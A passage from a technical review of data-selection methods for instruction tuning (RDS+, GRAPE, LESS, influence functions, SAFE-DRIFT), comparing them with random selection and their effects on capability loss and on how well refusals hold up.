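| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, equal shares from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Prompt helps least with the answer (IFD) | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Separate embedding model (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Separate embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| LESS | 44.2 | | |
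| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

The large-pool comparison leaves out LESS because running it would have taken too much compute. Of the other methods, only RDS+ and one of the two embedding models beat the better random baseline in the last column. Drawing equal shares from each source raised the random baseline's score in that column by 3 points, so a method can look good or bad depending on which random baseline it is compared with.

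The perplexity rows partly support the likelihood view. Training on the highest-perplexity examples did far worse than training on randomly chosen ones, but training on examples with middling perplexity also did worse than random, by a smaller margin. Selecting by perplexity also changes which subjects and sources end up in the set, so these rows don't isolate the effect of likelihood.

Scoring can take much more compute than training. By the usual estimate, a forward pass takes a third as much compute per token as a training step. If all examples are equally long, scoring 5.8 million of them with one forward pass each takes about 97 times as much compute as training on 10,000 for two passes, but only about 3 times as much as training on 326,000 for two passes. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ started to be worth the extra compute when the selected set reached roughly 326,000 examples.

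The success of RDS+ also depends on details of how examples are represented. Xia and colleagues had tried a similar method that used only the last token's representation, and it averaged 42.8 on their three tests, below random choice. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, a 2026 follow-up to RDS+, reports that compressing the representations raised average scores by 0.7 to 1.5 points over RDS+ when selecting from 2 million examples. In that comparison, RDS+ scored slightly below training on the full pool.

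### The likeliest answer to each prompt

Both of those methods choose prompts and answers together. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, kept the prompts fixed and chose only the answers, which tests the likelihood view more cleanly. Their method, GRAPE, gathers several answers to each prompt from existing datasets or other models, computes each answer's probability under the starting model, which requires only forward passes, and trains on the most likely one.

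They applied it to 350,400 prompts with about a million answers from the training data of two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. The table shows averages over six scores for chat, reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding. (The published results label the last row "Highest", but the description of the baselines suggests that it holds the least likely answers.)

| Answer used for each prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
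|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least likely | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |

In all three models, the order matches what the likelihood view predicts. But most of the difference comes from chat, mathematics and coding. On MMLU, Qwen scored 73.3, 73.1 and 73.2 with the three sets of answers, so the choice of answers made no visible difference to its general knowledge. The results include no scores from before training, so they can't show whether likely answers were better at preserving old abilities or at teaching new ones.

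Answer length could account for some of the effect. The formula uses the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every token. An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each is about 4,700 times as likely as one of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, even though its perplexity is higher (2 versus 1.25). Unless the scores correct for length, the method will tend to choose short answers.

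Zhang, Dai and Peng took this idea further by training models on answers written by an already fine-tuned copy of the same model, and the results were worse. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 on coding and mathematics, compared with 36.8 when trained on the original dataset. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety. Likelihood therefore seems useful for choosing among answers from several outside sources, but not a good reason to train only on the model's own answers.

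### Why random choice is hard to beat

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used a range of published methods to choose 10,000 examples from large instruction datasets, and compared each method with five random draws. No method consistently beat random choice by more than 1 point. The paper also reports that no method's advantage was statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the test compared one average score with five random ones, its p-value could never fall below 1/6, however good the method was.

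Later results are similar for scores that rate examples one at a time. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five measures of how difficult an example is and found that choosing examples at random was consistently competitive with them and often the best. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers ranked 62,562 reasoning examples by how well structured they were and trained on the top quarter. They had predicted that this would beat training on a random quarter by more than 2 points, but it scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random quarter.

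The full set in that experiment also scored 69.5. When a random quarter of the data does about as well as all of it, the examples are largely interchangeable, and no selection method can do much better than random choice. A tie with random choice is then little evidence of whether the selection score works. The difficulty study had the same problem, since most of its models stopped improving once they had half the data.

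Selection has worked better when the pool was more mixed or the method aimed for variety. *H-MSAE* (2026) describes a method that selects examples across many concepts. Training on the 50,000 examples it chose from Tulu 3 gave better results than training on either a random 50,000 or the full 939,000 at three model sizes, with larger gains on subjective evaluations than on objective tests. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports that choosing 8,192 examples well could lower the test loss as much as doubling the size of a random sample. The gain was small when the pool and the target task came from the same dataset.

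For forecasting capability loss, the evidence favors measuring how close the data is to a particular ability over giving each example a general grade. Any general grade reflects a particular notion of quality. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), IFD did better than DEITA, a rival method, on a chat test, but DEITA did better on BBH.

### Tests of influence functions

LESS is closely related to influence functions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested three versions of influence functions on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, collected harmful answers from the fine-tuned models, and checked whether each method's top-ranked training example was one of the 20 harmful ones.

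With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, all three versions were right for Llama at least 92% of the time. With 230 harmless examples, the best was right 7.3% of the time, slightly below the 8% expected from guessing. Comparing internal representations was right 97.7% of the time. Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure: the approximations needed for models this large are inaccurate, fine-tuning often stops before the weights settle, and a change in the weights doesn't necessarily change the model's behavior.

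However, this test favors similarity over influence, because it counts an example as influential if it belongs to the same category as the answer, and similar texts usually do. A harmless example could affect harmful answers without resembling them, and the test would miss it. A direct check is to remove the top-ranked examples and train again. *DATE-LM* (2025) did this with planted false facts, and the retrained models repeated the falsehoods less often when influence-style methods, rather than simpler baselines, chose the examples to remove.

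More recent work leaves the question open. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the real effects of removing or reweighting data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly developed these methods separately from their tests, because an exact test requires retraining. Its own benchmark uses invented facts and changes one property of the data at a time. None of these tests measures capability loss, which comes from thousands of examples together rather than from ten that can be removed.

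### Gain on the wanted task and loss elsewhere

The studies of LESS, RDS+ and GRAPE examine which data makes a model best at the tests of interest. A developer worried about the alignment tax also needs to know how the same data affects the model's other abilities, because data that improves some can harm others. When Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples by IFD, the model trained on them scored 57.4 on the chat test AlpacaEval, 14 points above a model trained on a balanced random set. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, it scored 17.0, compared with 87.9 for the model trained on the random set.

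Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, measured both. Their method looks for data that helps the wanted task without changing the model's answers to a set of reference prompts. Drift on those prompts starts at its minimum of zero, so a first-order estimate would miss it. For a small weight change Δ, drift is about

½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly each direction in the weights affects the answers to the reference prompts. If g is the gradient of the loss on the wanted task, the best small step within a drift limit is usually proportional to

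−(F + αI)⁻¹ g,

where I is the identity matrix and a tighter limit means a smaller α. The method then picks examples whose combined gradients come close to this step. With no drift limit, it reduces to following g, the principle behind LESS.

For example, take two weights, with g = (2, 1) and an F that has 25 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Following the gradient mostly changes the first weight, which causes more drift than an equal change to the second. With α = 1, the step is instead proportional to (0.08, 0.5), apart from the sign, so it mostly changes the second weight. Compared with a gradient step of the same length, it produces 58% of the improvement on the wanted task and 8% of the drift.

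The results on real data were less favorable. Jung and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on a quarter of a medical question set, selected that quarter in five different ways, and averaged three runs for each. MedQA is the target task, TruthfulQA tests for common falsehoods, and BBQ tests for social bias. The last column is the loss on TruthfulQA divided by the gain on MedQA.

| Selection method | MedQA | TruthfulQA | BBQ | TruthfulQA points lost per MedQA point gained |
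|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching word patterns (DSIR) | +3.9 | −8.3 | −0.4 | 2.1 |
| Random | +3.3 | −6.9 | −2.6 | 2.1 |
| Diverse gradients (Prismatic) | +2.7 | −8.0 | −7.1 | 3.0 |
| LESS | +2.1 | −6.2 | +1.4 | 3.0 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +1.5 | −3.8 | +0.7 | 2.5 |

SAFE-DRIFT lost the least on TruthfulQA but also gained the least on MedQA, and it lost more TruthfulQA points per MedQA point gained than random selection did. These ratios are rough because the gains are small and vary between runs. Even so, a developer might get a similar result by training on random data for a shorter time.

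SAFE-DRIFT did better when the target task was following instructions. It had the largest gain on that task, and MMLU rose by 0.5 points, compared with a fall of 0.8 under random selection, though that difference is within the variation between runs. When the target task was emotional support, scores on grade-school mathematics rose with every method, so there was no loss to prevent. LESS did worse than random selection on the target task in three of the four settings that Jung and colleagues tried.

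SAFE-DRIFT forecasts drift before the final run. Across different drift limits in the medical setting, predicted and measured drift had a rank correlation of 0.97. The forecast was less reliable for comparing selection methods. In tests on five models, the data SAFE-DRIFT selected always had the lowest predicted drift but had the lowest measured drift on only two. Drift also can't be used to predict whether a score will fall, since looser limits tended to go with more damage in the medical setting but more improvement in the emotional support setting.

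Zhang, Wu and Du (2026), in *NADS*, also choose data to protect old abilities, but they first complete a fine-tuning run without protection. They measure how far the resulting model has drifted on a pool of synthetic texts and select a varied set of texts with high drift. They then restart fine-tuning, this time training the model to keep its original predictions on those texts. The drift scores track how much the model's loss on each text has risen. Computing them requires a full fine-tuning run, so the method can repair damage but cannot predict it before training.

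### Protecting refusals during later training

A simpler score, the length of each example's gradient under the starting model, has worked well for a related problem. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to train safety-tuned models on ordinary tasks without weakening their refusals, which is the reverse of the alignment tax problem.

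They trained two models on 3,000 examples chosen in three ways from Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset. The table shows how often attacks then got the models to answer harmful requests.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients of medium length | 5.8% | 4.9% |

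The examples with the largest gradients mostly had very short answers, such as classifications, which conflict with an assistant's wordier style. In longer experiments with four tasks in a row, examples with small gradients protected refusals even better than those with medium gradients, but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

Those experiments also measured how much the models forgot of each earlier task, which is closer to capability loss. For Qwen3-4B, medium-gradient selection cut forgetting from 19.8 points with random selection to 4.3. For the other two models, random selection caused no forgetting on average, while medium-gradient selection caused a loss of just under 2 points. On four tests of commonsense reasoning and general knowledge, the two methods mostly produced scores within a point or two of each other. Selecting data by this score therefore reliably protected refusals,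 but it protected other abilities in only one of the three models.

Using the method in reverse, to filter safety data, would not be easy either. In the earlier measurements on Llama-3-8B, fixed refusals had gradients eight times as long as those of natural answers, so the filter would discard them first. That might preserve the model's reasoning, but it could also remove much of the data that teaches the model to refuse.

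### The same choice under the bounds

Ivison and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of 939,000 examples from the Tulu 3 pool. They drew one set at random, in equal shares from each source, and chose the examples in another for their similarity to Arena Hard, a collection of difficult chat requests. A developer choosing between these two sets before training could consult either the selection score or the domain adaptation bounds.

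The selection score favors the Arena Hard set, and the model trained on that set was better at chat, scoring 84.5 on AlpacaEval compared with 72.4 for the model trained on the random set. But it scored only 66.3 on SQuAD, compared with 87.4, and its average over seven tests was 7.4 points lower. The selection score did not predict these losses. On an older pool, by contrast, choosing data by similarity to Arena Hard produced a model that beat balanced random choice by 2.9 points on average.

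The bounds depend on the distance from each dataset to the ability at risk. For reading comprehension, they would probably favor the random set, which is the safer choice, because it should contain more passages with questions. They would not show how much of the ability could be lost, since they rule out almost no outcomes when a classifier can easily tell the training data from the test data.

The two approaches disagree here mainly because they measure closeness to different things. If a developer also scores each dataset for its similarity to reading problems, the selection score becomes a rough, model-based version of the distance in the bounds. When Ivison and colleagues selected examples for all seven tests at once, the model scored 90.2 on SQuAD and 80.2 on AlpacaEval. Selecting data this way protects only the abilities the developer thinks to include.
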